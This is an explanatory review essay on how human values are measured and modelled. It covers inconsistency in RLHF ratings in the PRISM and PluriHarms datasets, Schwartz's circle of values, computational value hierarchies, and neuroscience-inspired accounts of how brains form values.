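Developers who use RLHF train models on people's ratings, usually without checking whether the same person would give the same rating again. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine ratings from different people. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds: non-attitudes, which carry no information about the rater's values; constructed preferences, which carry some; measurement artefacts, which come from faults in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task; and genuine preferences, which they expect to be common when one reply is clearly better than another.

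They looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. The first was PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant's favourite model then gave two replies to each later message.

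The second dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). The prompts deliberately range from mild to severe, with extra weight on borderline cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored similar items at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rater's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

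The two PRISM figures look incompatible, probably because they describe different sets of pairs. An appendix that uses the same similarity cut-off reports a larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, and the median of 56.4% fits that set much better. A median can also exceed the overall rate if a few people supply most of the consistent pairs, but that explanation is less likely.

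Most pairs in the larger set are probably different replies to the same message, because four replies make six pairs and the opening messages alone could supply up to 48,000 pairs. Someone who scores a good reply 80 and a poor one 40 is doing what the researchers asked. The median therefore doesn't show that a typical rater gives conflicting scores to more than half of similar items. The 19.9% figure is a better estimate of inconsistency, but it is probably still too high, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies.

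The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% has a similar problem. No prompt appears twice in that dataset, so the researchers compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered one prompt worse in four of the pairs, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. The figure counts every gap of 15 points or more, including about 106 in which a rater scored the worse prompt higher, as the researchers thought a sensible rater would.

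The other three pairs are a fairer test because the researchers judged the two versions in each to be equivalent. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Even these pairs may not be fully equivalent. In one pair, both prompts ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one adds "without exploiting them". In a different pair, the researchers treated a stated safe purpose as a reason for a lower score. One researcher made all of these judgments. A follow-up survey of new participants also found some sensitivity to wording, but it had only 15 people and two pairs of prompts.

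### Forty-four repeated ratings

PRISM allows a stricter test, because some people rated the same reply more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone scored identical replies from the same model to the same message at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases by hand.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
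| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 |

The researchers called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of any preference the rater might have about the reply. All 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk fell into that category, but this follows almost directly from the definition. The line between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is also blurred, since the researchers concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce the same scores.

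The table includes only inconsistent cases, so it doesn't show how often people rate the same reply the same way twice. It also provides little evidence about values, because only four of the 44 cases involved an ethical or political question. The paper nevertheless argues that unstable answers are common in the value judgments that matter most for alignment.

The researchers describe the repeated ratings as coming from different occasions, which may be wrong for some of them. After the opening message, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model at a time, and short replies can easily be identical. One participant thanked the model for its investment advice and scored two identical replies 100 and 50. It's unlikely that anyone had that conversation twice. The participant may have seen both copies together and assumed that the task was to pick a favourite. If so, the difference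 in scores came from a flaw in the form, not a change of mind, but it would still mislead a reward model trained on both.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Random errors in ratings would matter less if they left the average unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that in PluriHarms they don't. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and calculated, for each person and theme,

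inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance in a random set of the person's scores

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most raters' average ratio was below 1. The more consistent half of raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

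According to the paper's summary, removing the most inconsistent raters shifts average scores by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both numbers look too high. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6.

To test the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted it as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from. The researchers don't say how many verdicts would change if they removed half the raters at random.

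It's also doubtful that the ratio measures instability. Suppose one rater gives 80 to every prompt about privacy, while another gives 20 to a question about how a school records grades and 90 to a request for a pupil's home address. The second rater is paying closer attention to each prompt but gets the higher inconsistency score. The first also looks stricter, because even mild prompts get 80. So the link between consistency and strictness could arise because some people rate the general topic rather than the specific request.

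The researchers checked whether age, politics, education or personality predicted the ratio, and found almost nothing. They didn't test whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would improve a trained model, and they describe this as an open question.

### Could it just be noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging many people's ratings of the same item cancels out only random errors. If most people find one wording more alarming than another, adding raters makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

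Their own results suggest that averaging often works. On the app-security pair, 22% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. The averages on a pair about Goldman Sachs executives were identical. Only the reactor pair's averages differed much, at 79.6 and 64.7, and a developer who used only one version of that prompt could not detect the difference.

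A statistician might instead propose a richer model of the noise that gives each rater their own level of reliability. The researchers agree that such models exist but argue that different failures need different remedies. In their view, a developer should discard a non-attitude but respond to a constructed preference by improving the question. This is their stronger argument, since a single score of 50 looks the same whether the rater was torn or had no opinion. They also argue that a standard noise model would work badly when errors lean towards leniency, but a model can include each rater's leniency as well.

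The raters may have given inconsistent answers because they were bored. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with the wording and content of the prompts. But they give no figures for the attention checks, and boredom would explain the three scores for "Hello" rather well.

An unstable answer can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers reply A to reply B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can make sense.

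Other results from the two datasets suggest that the ratings are partly stable. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted a person's harm ratings significantly better when tailored to that person. This wouldn't happen if the ratings were mostly random, although some of the gain could come from habits such as using only the top of the scale. In PRISM, people who asked the models nearly identical questions, such as "Does God exist?", differed in how they rated the replies.

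PRISM offers less support for the idea that people can say in advance what they will prefer. Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was to them that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation.

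### Asking better questions

The cheapest remedy is to repeat some of the items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each person's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. For a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. Developers of important datasets could also write a second version of 10–15% of the items, to see whether the wording changes the scores. For the most important datasets, they recommend asking people to rate 20–30% of the items again after a week or two, and interviewing 10 to 20 of them about how they reached their judgments. This would raise the cost by at least half.

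Developers could also let people say that they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. PRISM let participants mark a detailed question as not applicable and explain in their own words what was good or bad about a conversation, but they still had to score a reply to "Hello". PluriHarms, which is newer, has no repeated prompts.

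Asking people the same question repeatedly doesn't show whether they understand it the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet each may give the same score every time. A question has measurement invariance if it means the same thing to different groups of people. Researchers can test for this by finding people from different groups who answer related questions alike, then checking whether their answers to this question differ. Interviews can help explain any difference. If raters understand the question differently, the developer needs to rewrite it, but if they understand it the same way and still disagree, it may make sense to give different users different answers.

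The student who was satisfied with his bids and choices hardly varied either, so repeating the questions would also have missed the contradiction between them. A developer would have to ask him for both to find it, and would then have to decide which to believe.

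## What structure do psychologists find in human values?

People may change their score for a chatbot reply, or their choice between two bets, within a day. Psychologists who study values ask about broader goals, such as safety or independence, and average several answers on each. They then look at which goals people rate highly together. Their most widely used theory, which Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992, is that human values form a circle.

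### Ten values, or nineteen

Earlier psychologists mostly drew up lists. Allport and Vernon proposed six types of value in 1931, and Milton Rokeach proposed 36 values in 1973. Schwartz looked for values that people in every society would recognise, since everyone has a body to look after, has to cooperate with others and belongs to groups that need to survive. He identified ten, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided several of these more finely and added two, making nineteen.

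| Group | Original ten | Refined nineteen |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Freedom of thought, freedom of action, stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, power over people, power over resources |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal security, a secure society, obeying rules, not upsetting people, tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Being dependable, caring for one's own group, tolerance, justice for all, protecting nature |
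| On the borders between groups | Hedonism | Hedonism, face (protecting one's public image), humility |

The first four groups in the table follow the same order around the circle, which closes with self-transcendence next to openness to change. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both. For example, a trip to a theme park may satisfy both stimulation and hedonism. Values on opposite sides conflict, so someone who takes a risky job for the excitement usually gives up some security.

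Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, where each colour shades into the next. He wrote in 1992 that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary", so whether there are ten values or nineteen depends on where researchers draw the lines. A finer division can still be useful. The original theory put valuing a secure society and valuing one's own safety together under security. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued a secure society were more likely to think immigration harmful, but valuing their own safety made no difference.

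To measure the nineteen values, Schwartz wrote 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value. One describes someone who wants to be wealthy. Respondents rate how similar they are to each person, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". They don't have to name their own values, which helps if they have never put them into words. Four of the six answers express some similarity, because people tend to approve of most values and need room to show which they care about more.

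Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores, because some people rate everything as important, and calculate how strongly each pair of values correlates across people. Multidimensional scaling turns these correlations into a map, much as one could draw a map of a country from the distances between its towns. Suppose stimulation has a correlation of 0.4 with hedonism and −0.5 with a secure society. The computer would place hedonism close to stimulation and a secure society far away, adjusting all nineteen points until the distances fitted the 171 correlations as well as possible.

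Subtracting each person's average rating guarantees that some values will look opposed, because nobody can rate everything above their own average. It doesn't determine which ones, so the order of the values around the circle is a real test of the theory.

### How well the circle holds up

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) ran the largest test of the nineteen values, using answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups to 32 language versions of the questionnaire. When they pooled the groups, all nineteen values fell in the predicted order. They then rotated each group's map to match the pooled map as closely as possible and scored the match, counting anything above 0.90 as good. All 49 groups scored above 0.90 on the map's first dimension, and 40 did on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed on the second, with scores below 0.85.

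Few psychological theories have done this well in so many places. But most of the groups were convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit), and the rotation gives each group its best chance of matching. The scores for some individual values are also unreliable. For humility, the three answers were acceptably consistent in only four groups.

The questionnaire worked less well for achievement and the two kinds of power, which people clearly told apart in only about half of the groups. The fit tended to be worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people facing scarcity have less reason to distinguish between forms of self-interest, although poor translation or unfamiliarity with questionnaires might have the same effect. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that attempts to validate the theory in China have given inconsistent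 results.

In a typical group, people rank caring for those close to them highest and power lowest. A developer can't use these data to conclude that people in one country value tradition more than people in another, because they failed the test of measurement invariance needed to compare average scores.

### Do values predict what people do?

Values predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. Bardi and Schwartz chose actions that ought to express each of the ten values and asked people how often they did them (described in Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019, *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*). Each set of actions correlated most strongly with its intended value. These correlations were stronger for stimulation, tradition and hedonism than for benevolence, security, achievement and conformity, possibly because most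 people help their friends and lock their doors whatever they value most.

For comparison, Skimina and colleagues cite a personality study of 200 everyday behaviours. Even for the ten behaviours most closely linked to each trait, the average correlation ranged from 0.18 for emotional stability to 0.36 for extraversion. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the differences between people. Schwartz's questionnaire did at least predict helpful behaviour, mental health and care for the environment better than two other measures of values in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*. That study set out to compare seven measures but dropped four as unreliable.

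A value may also strongly motivate a behaviour but correlate only weakly with it. One smoker might quit to obey a doctor and another to be free of the habit. Conformity would motivate the first smoker and self-direction the second, but across many such people the two effects could cancel out, leaving no correlation between quitting and either value.

People's priorities at a given moment also differ from their general priorities. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) asked 374 people during their daily lives how important various values were to them, covering 13,873 actions in total. The rankings differed substantially from the same people's general priorities. The researchers concluded that the importance of a value at a given moment depends more on the situation than on the person's general ranking. An AI could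 therefore infer rather little about whether a smoker wants a cigarette after dinner if it had only the information that the smoker values health highly.

### Differences between people are not parts of a mind

Schwartz's circle mainly describes how people differ from one another. A pattern across people may not hold within any one of them, so the circle may not describe a mind with one part that produces benevolence and another that produces power. Suppose three climbers rate, from 1 to 6, how much stimulation and security matter to them, once at home and once on a rock face.

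| Climber | At home: stimulation, security | Climbing: stimulation, security | Average: stimulation, security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4, 1 | 6, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Ben | 3, 2 | 5, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Cath | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 3, 4 |

The more a climber values stimulation on average, the less she values security, yet each climber values both more while climbing. An AI that assumed the pattern across climbers also held within each one would wrongly expect a climber to care less about her ropes as the climb became more exciting.

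Schwartz's theory does claim that the circle arises because individuals experience conflicts between values when they act. Some evidence supports this. In the study of daily life, the circle appeared only in actions that people had chosen freely. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The structure of intraindividual value change*, followed people over time in four studies and found that when one value became more important to someone, compatible values also tended to become more important and conflicting values less important.

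Reaction times also suggest that people's memories link values in roughly the way the theory predicts. In *Basic human values*, Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2006) asked people to rate values in pairs. People rated the second value faster when it was compatible with or opposed to the first than when the two were unrelated.

Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states*, compared patterns across people with patterns within each person, for both general priorities and momentary ones. All four structures fitted the circle only partly. The partial fit within individuals suggests that the circle doesn't arise only from comparing people, but it doesn't explain why some values rise and fall together. Stimulation and hedonism might do so because one process in the brain drives both, or because some situations, such as parties, offer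 both.

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, makes the bolder claim that evolution gave people several distinct sources of moral intuition. The theory's original list was care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Much of the evidence again comes from questionnaires that compare people. One well-known result is that conservatives give loyalty, authority and purity more weight than liberals do. The Many Labs 2 project replicated this in 2018, with a smaller effect. The list of foundations has proved less stable. Iurino and Saucier reported in 2020 that the five-part structure fitted poorly across 27 countries, and in 2023 Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality. Even if the foundations are separate parts of the mind, the number of factors in a questionnaire is weak evidence of how many there are.

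### Value scores as targets for AI

In *Value FULCRA* (2024), Yao and colleagues scored chatbot answers on Schwartz's ten values and proposed training a model towards a chosen profile of scores. A profile is a more informative target than a single number for "better", and developers can see which values they have picked.

*Value Portrait*, a 2025 benchmark by Han and colleagues, links answers to values in another way. People rated how closely each answer matched their own thinking, and the researchers measured which values those people held. An answer counts as benevolent if people who score high on benevolence tend to agree with it. This is a sensible way to avoid relying on the researchers' own impressions, but the labels reflect a pattern across people, so a model trained on them might learn to sound like a benevolent person without learning when such a person would put somebody else first.

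A profile of scores also leaves out the rate at which someone would trade one value for another. Two smokers may both rate health at 5 and pleasure at 4, yet one would give up cigarettes to live one year longer and the other only to live ten years longer. The nineteen values also don't separately include some that matter greatly in particular cultures. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of cross-cultural research, found 13 articles that measured filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents. Schwartz's questionnaire would spread it over tradition, conformity and caring for one's own group.

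### From fairness to hospital beds

An AI can't act on "be fair" until someone specifies what would count as fair. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes arranging each value as a hierarchy, with the abstract value at the top, narrower interpretations below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Each entry has an importance, which in the paper's examples ranges from −1 for something people oppose to 1 for something they consider vital.

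They developed the idea partly through uHelp, an app that people use to find help with everyday tasks. A group of single parents understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who asked for help and never offered any. That definition made no sense to a group supporting older people, who were supposed to receive help without repaying it. This group understood fairness as sharing the work equally among the volunteers. Both groups can use the same hierarchy by giving zero importance to whatever doesn't apply to them.

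The framework borrows Schwartz's idea that people rank values by importance, but not his list of values. In a longer paper, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), the two researchers say that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia held quite different values, and that designers should ask the people affected what they value. They are also working with doctors at a hospital in Barcelona, three of whom agreed that justice came first there, followed by avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and doing good.

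A shortage of beds would put that ranking to use. Osman and d'Inverno suggest scoring a policy with a simple formula:

alignment = sum of (importance × degree of satisfaction) / number of properties

Suppose a hospital decides that fairness requires prompt care for urgent patients and reasonable waits for everyone else. It considers two policies and measures how well each meets these requirements by the share of patients who get a bed in time.

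| Property | Importance | Sickest first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients get a bed the same day | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Other patients get a bed within a week | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Alignment with fairness | | 0.55 | 0.475 |

Treating the sickest first scores (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.55, so it wins. But if the hospital gives both properties an importance of 1, first come, first served wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Treating the sickest first wins only if urgent care is more than 1.25 times as important as reasonable waits.

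The one-week deadline also affects which policy wins. Suppose that allowing two weeks raises the second row to 0.7 for sickest first and 0.95 for first come, first served. With equal importance, sickest first now wins by 0.80 to about 0.73. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to agree on the abstract values and engineers to define the properties. An engineer who thought the deadline was a technical detail could therefore end up choosing the policy.

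The formula also lets a good result on one property make up for a bad result on another. But a doctor might reject any policy that leaves half of the urgent patients without a bed, no matter how short the other waits are. Osman and d'Inverno allow other formulas, but someone has to choose which one to use.

Their rule requires the importance of a value to be an average of the entries directly below it, so it can't be higher than all of them or lower than all of them. With entries of 1 and 0.5, fairness gets 0.75. Oddly, if the hospital then adds a minor requirement with an importance of 0.3, fairness drops to 0.6, even though nobody has come to care less about it.

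A precise definition can also be wrong. The single parents' rule, in words, is that people shouldn't ask for more help than they offer. But the formula printed in both papers requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be greater than 1, and the score rises as requests increase. Software that followed it would give the highest scores to a community in which everyone asked for help and hardly anyone offered it. This is presumably a slip, and it is easy to correct only because the authors also stated the rule in words.

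### Why anyone would want to conquer the world

Osman and d'Inverno begin with values that people can already name. *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) describes how a person might come to hold them, using three levels. Basic values, at the bottom, are experiences that feel good or bad without any learning, such as food, pain and admiration. Contextual values, in the middle, are things worth doing in a particular setting because they lead to those experiences. Ultimate values, at the top, are general aims that a person pursues in every setting.

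Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, who has to choose between a life of conquest, one of philosophy and one of luxury. Each aim determines what he should do in each setting, and each action has some chance of being rewarding.

| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Charge: 0.9 | Flee: 0.2 | Flee: 0.2 |
| Palace | Motivate the nobles: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Drink: 0.6 |
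| Public square | Parade: 0.9 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | Court women: 0.3 |

In the model, the brain treats reward as given and uses Bayes' rule to infer which aim would best explain it. If Alexander expects each setting equally often and initially considers the three aims equally likely, conquest gets a probability of 0.5 and the other two get 0.25 each. Rigoli gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which would require different starting assumptions, but conquest is the most probable aim in both cases.

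Alexander then pursues conquest for its own sake, even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. Rigoli suggests that the brain works like this because a general rule saves effort. For example, someone who never lies doesn't have to calculate the benefits of each lie. A person can also pursue an ultimate value energetically and still be miserable, like a believer who thinks the purpose of life is to atone for sins and that every alternative leads to hell.

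The model includes lapses, which the rational account of values in de Font-Reaulx's work doesn't allow for. Rigoli describes an alcoholic whose ultimate value is family life but who is overwhelmed by the sight of a drink. The cue makes one setting so prominent that the brain briefly picks whatever is best in that setting. On this view, a smoker's wish to quit is the aim they would choose with no cigarettes around, and the craving after dinner is a response to a cue. An AI would then have a reason to trust the smoker's wish to quit over their purchase of cigarettes.

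Rigoli's own numbers don't quite produce the lapse. If all three settings are equally likely, the sight of the palace raises the probability of luxury to 0.34, but conquest remains more likely at 0.39. Luxury overtakes conquest only if Alexander expects to spend more than about 42% of his life in the palace, with the rest divided equally between the other two settings.

The larger weakness is that Rigoli reports no experiment and chose the probabilities for illustration. By choosing different probabilities, someone could explain Alexander's conquests by a love of admiration or by a fear of shame. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to measure which experiences were rewarding to his brain.

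## How might the brain build values?

Rigoli's model describes how a brain might settle on an aim such as conquest, but not what an aim physically is. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) and Beren Millidge's 2023 blog post on the "computational anatomy" of values each propose an answer. Both start from reinforcement learning and describe a value as a concept that the brain has come to treat as good or bad, but they differ on how the concept forms.

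### Why a ranking is not enough

People's preferences are often too inconsistent to fit a utility function, but Sotala thinks this is far from the worst problem with defining values as a ranking of options. A ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, and he argues that this causes four other problems.

The first is that a ranking can't represent a conflict within one person, like that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Small children have such conflicts too. In one test, a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and gets the treats on whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. An observer who looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

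A ranking also leaves out what an experience feels like, so it doesn't capture the difference between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. Some interventions suppress wanting without affecting liking, and others do the reverse. Sotala's intuition is that something a person both wants and likes should count for more than something they only want, such as a cigarette that a smoker craves but no longer enjoys.

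Third, a ranking records what someone prefers now without indicating how that might change. Finally, it doesn't show how to apply an old preference to a new situation. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes existed, every flight across the country risked countless suits for trespass. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946 because "common sense revolts at the idea" of such suits. Sotala suggests that the new rule took little of value from landowners and made air travel possible. An AI given only the fact that owners preferred unlimited control couldn't have worked this out. It would also have needed information about why they wanted it, such as for privacy or room to build.

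### Concepts that carry feelings

A reinforcement learner has to recognise what an unfamiliar situation has in common with earlier ones before it can apply its value function, or estimate of future reward. Sotala suggests that the brain uses concepts for this, grouping together situations that lead to similar rewards. He cites DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing AI, which learned to represent two Space Invaders screens similarly if they had similar expected scores, even when they looked different.

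Sotala defines human values as concepts that generalise from situations in which a person has received rewards. The person comes to value those situations for their own sake, and the concept carries a good or bad feeling that encodes at least part of the brain's value function. For example, someone whose friends have comforted and amused them may form a concept of friendship that feels good, and may still value a friend who no longer does either.

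Feelings behave somewhat like a value function. Someone who fears snakes may start to avoid the zoo, and then people who might suggest going there. A reinforcement learner similarly passes the value of one state back to the states that lead to it. Feelings also change with the body's needs. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they lack salt they want it, even before they have tasted it while short of salt. This supports Sotala's claim that the brain adjusts values to circumstances. It fits less well with the claim that values come from past rewards, because these rats wanted something they had always disliked.

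Sotala bases his definition mainly on liking, so that it leaves out compulsions, but calls this choice a preliminary conjecture. He also concedes that the theory is too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. It can represent a smoker's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a smoker, but it needs another mechanism to explain why the smoker still smokes. This gap is serious because inner conflict was his first objection to rankings.

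### Millidge's five parts

Millidge gives a more detailed but speculative account of how the brain might build values, and expects many parts of it to be wrong. The account involves five parts or processes, and a value takes a different form in each.

| Part | What it learns from | What a value is there |
|---|---|---|
| World model (cortex) | Predicting what comes next, including what people say | A concept, stored near related concepts |
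| Basic reinforcement learner (basal ganglia, deep in the brain) | Primary rewards such as food | Only a tendency to repeat what worked |
| Planner (prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead) | Rewards for trains of thought that succeed | A condition that a plan has to meet |
| Reward model (areas that release dopamine, with input from the cortex) | Primary rewards and signals from the cortex | The valence of a concept, meaning how good or bad it registers as being |
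| Habits of thought (prefrontal cortex) | Repeated success in thinking a certain way | A routine for judging situations |

The brain's world model learns about values the same way it learns about chairs. People constantly talk about fairness and loyalty and use them to judge one another, so a brain that learns to predict speech will form clear concepts of both. At this stage, a person can know exactly what loyalty is without caring about it.

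When a person has an urgent need, such as hunger, the planner mostly makes plans to meet it. When the person is fed and safe, primary rewards provide little guidance, and Millidge thinks the planner relies on the world model instead. The planner sets a condition, such as "what I should do", and the world model fills in what usually goes with it. Millidge compares this to software that has learned how to prompt a language model. The resulting plan depends on what the person's culture associates with "should".

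The reward model explains how someone comes to care about an abstract idea. It receives signals from the cortex that can override a crude reaction, which is how a person can stay calm when looking at a photograph of a snake. The same connection lets an abstract concept produce its own reward signal, which then trains the planner. So the brain can partly train itself to pursue ideas it first learned from conversation.

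Valence also spreads between concepts that are close together in the world model. Suppose the reward model scores a concept by multiplying its coordinates by fixed weights and adding the results. A voter's favourite policy is at (1, 0) and an unrelated policy is at (0, 1). With weights of 1 and 0, the favourite scores 1 and the other scores 0. If the voter's friends keep mentioning the two together, the second policy may drift to (0.6, 0.8), where it scores 0.6. The voter now likes it, although nobody has offered a reward or an argument for it. Millidge thinks much propaganda works this way, and that the same process explains why people's opinions on unrelated political issues tend to correlate.

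### How a child might learn honesty

Suppose a small girl breaks a cup, denies it and escapes a scolding. Her basal ganglia strengthen her tendency to deny things. Meanwhile she hears stories in which liars come to a bad end, and her world model places honesty close to "good" and "brave".

A few years later she owns up to something and her parents praise her. Because she already has a clear concept of honesty, her reward model can easily attach the praise to that concept rather than to the one confession. She starts to feel pleased when she thinks of herself as honest. By adulthood, she has a habit of imagining how she would explain herself if the truth came out.

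She then sells a car with a faulty gearbox. Her world model predicts that the buyer will pay £500 less if she mentions the fault. Her planner produces a plan to say nothing if it starts from "get a good price", and a plan to tell the buyer if it starts from "what I should do". The second plan has the higher valence and her habit favours it too, so she mentions the fault.

If she were about to lose her home, basic needs would have more influence on her plans, and she might follow her old tendency to deny things. She could still sincerely call honesty one of her values, because her concept of honesty and its valence would not have changed.

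Her values can also contradict each other. If a friend asks her to cover up a mistake, she may see both loyalty and honesty as good even though they require opposite actions, and nothing in this design forces the reward model to be consistent. Conversation can change what she does too. A colleague might persuade her that checking a used car is the buyer's job. Her world model would then represent keeping quiet about the gearbox as less like "lying" and more like "bargaining", so she would feel better about it even if she disliked lying as much as ever. Millidge's explanation is that no part of the brain stores a fixed utility function that further learning can't change.

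### What would count against this account?

Millidge's account can explain why the woman tells the truth, why she lies and why she changes her mind, so it also needs to rule something out. It does make one distinctive prediction, that a concept can gain value merely by appearing alongside others. Researchers could test this by inventing a word and repeatedly showing it next to admired words, without ever linking it to a reward or a useful result. Millidge's account implies that people will come to like whatever the word refers to. De Font-Reaulx's theory implies that they won't, because it derives new values from beliefs about consequences, and the procedure doesn't change those beliefs. Sotala's definition is less clear, because it starts from rewarded situations but also lets feelings spread to related concepts.

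Another prediction is that knowing what a value means and caring about it depend on different parts of the brain. *Nonlinear Associations between Human Values and Neuroanatomy* (Zacharopoulos, Hanel and colleagues) describes a 2009 study by Zahn and colleagues that supports this. The 2009 study linked the abstract meaning of values to part of the right temporal lobe, and their motivational force to frontal areas and structures below the cortex. But many theories separate knowledge from motivation, so the finding doesn't favour Millidge's in particular.

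Zacharopoulos and colleagues also looked for Schwartz's circle of values in brain structure. They scanned 85 students and correlated structural measures with each of the ten values. As they had predicted, the correlations rose and fell in a wave around the circle for white matter and for several frontal regions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neighbouring values in the circle already correlate with each other, so anything related to one of them, even height, would tend to produce a similar wave.

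Some researchers think innate drives shape adult values much more than Millidge allows. A separate dispute concerns an implication of Millidge's account, that a language model trained on human writing should form human-like concepts of value.

### Does the brain use a common scale?

In Millidge's account, the reward model has to compare honesty with £500. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the brain has a single scale, or "common currency", for such comparisons. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* (2013) gives the example of choosing between chocolate and salad. Chocolate tastes better and salad is healthier, so comparing them requires weighing taste against health.

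Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher are among the best-known supporters of a common scale. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) summarises the evidence from brain scans. Activity in two regions in particular, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, increases with the expected value of what people are offered. Both regions respond to food, money, attractive faces and even moral outcomes, and their activity predicts which of these options people will choose.

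A common scale would also be efficient. To compare 20 goods, a brain would need 190 exchange rates if it stored one for every pair, but only 20 values if it used a single scale.

Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, tested whether the signal depends on which sense people use. People chose between a safe option and a lottery whose details they either saw or heard. A program trained to read the lottery's value from brain activity in the visual trials could also read it in the spoken trials, and vice versa, so it is unlikely that the program was detecting sights or sounds. But the choices involved only lotteries and safe options, so the experiment doesn't show that the brain puts money and friendship on the same scale.

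### The case against a common scale

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain doesn't normally use a common scale of value to make choices, though it may be able to calculate values when it has to. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, is the region researchers most often credit with representing value. Under Hayden and Niv's strict definition, an orange must have a value of its own, in units that also apply to cars and free time, and not just a rank above an apple.

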